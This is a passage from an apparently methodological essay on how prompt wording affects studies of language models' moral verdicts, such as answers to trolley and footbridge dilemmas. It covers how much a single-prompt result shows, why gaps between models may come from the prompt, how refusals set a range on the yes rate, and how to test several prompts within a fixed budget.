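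A fixed prompt is most justified when studying a product that uses one. If an advice app always sends the same instructions and list of verdicts, the company needs to know how the model behaves with exactly those, and averaging over other instructions would obscure this. Röttger and colleagues recommend making such local claims about a particular use. But the app's users still describe their quarrels in their own words, so the company should vary the stories in its tests even if it never varies the instructions or verdicts.

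### What a reader can still infer

A single-prompt result is good evidence of how that version of the model answered that prompt at around that date. It can also refute a sweeping claim. If one prompt reliably gets a yes to pushing in the footbridge case, it is false that the model never endorses pushing, however many other prompts get a no.

To infer a model's stance from a single-prompt study, the reader has to estimate how much the rate would vary with wording. In Dana's dilemma, new wordings typically differed from the average by about 18 percentage points. With that much variation, a rate of 80% on a single wording is consistent with a stance anywhere from about 45% to 100%. "Permissible" is then the better guess, but an even split is still possible. A rate near 0% or 100% is stronger evidence, especially in a clear case, but GPT-4o-mini's rate on the footbridge case was 7% or less with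 three prompts and then 92% with another.

A gap between two models' verdicts deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Giving both models the same prompt cancels only the effects they share, and the prompts that moved GPT-4o by 86 points on the trolley problem didn't move o3-mini at all. Without evidence that the models respond similarly to wording, even a very large gap may be due to the prompt.

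If a study reports its refusals, the reader can find the possible range of the yes rate by counting them all as no and then all as yes. For o1-mini on the footbridge case, counting refusals and evasions this way gives a range of 40% to 81%. Such a range applies only to the prompt tested. For GPT-4o on the original trolley prompt, the range is 14% to 83%, but the yes rate on the described version of the case was 100%, which is outside that range.

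A study can test several prompts without sending more requests than a study that repeats one. Pfeffer and colleagues sent 4,000 requests using one prompt per dilemma, while Himmelreich compared four prompts on twice as many models with 3,200 requests.
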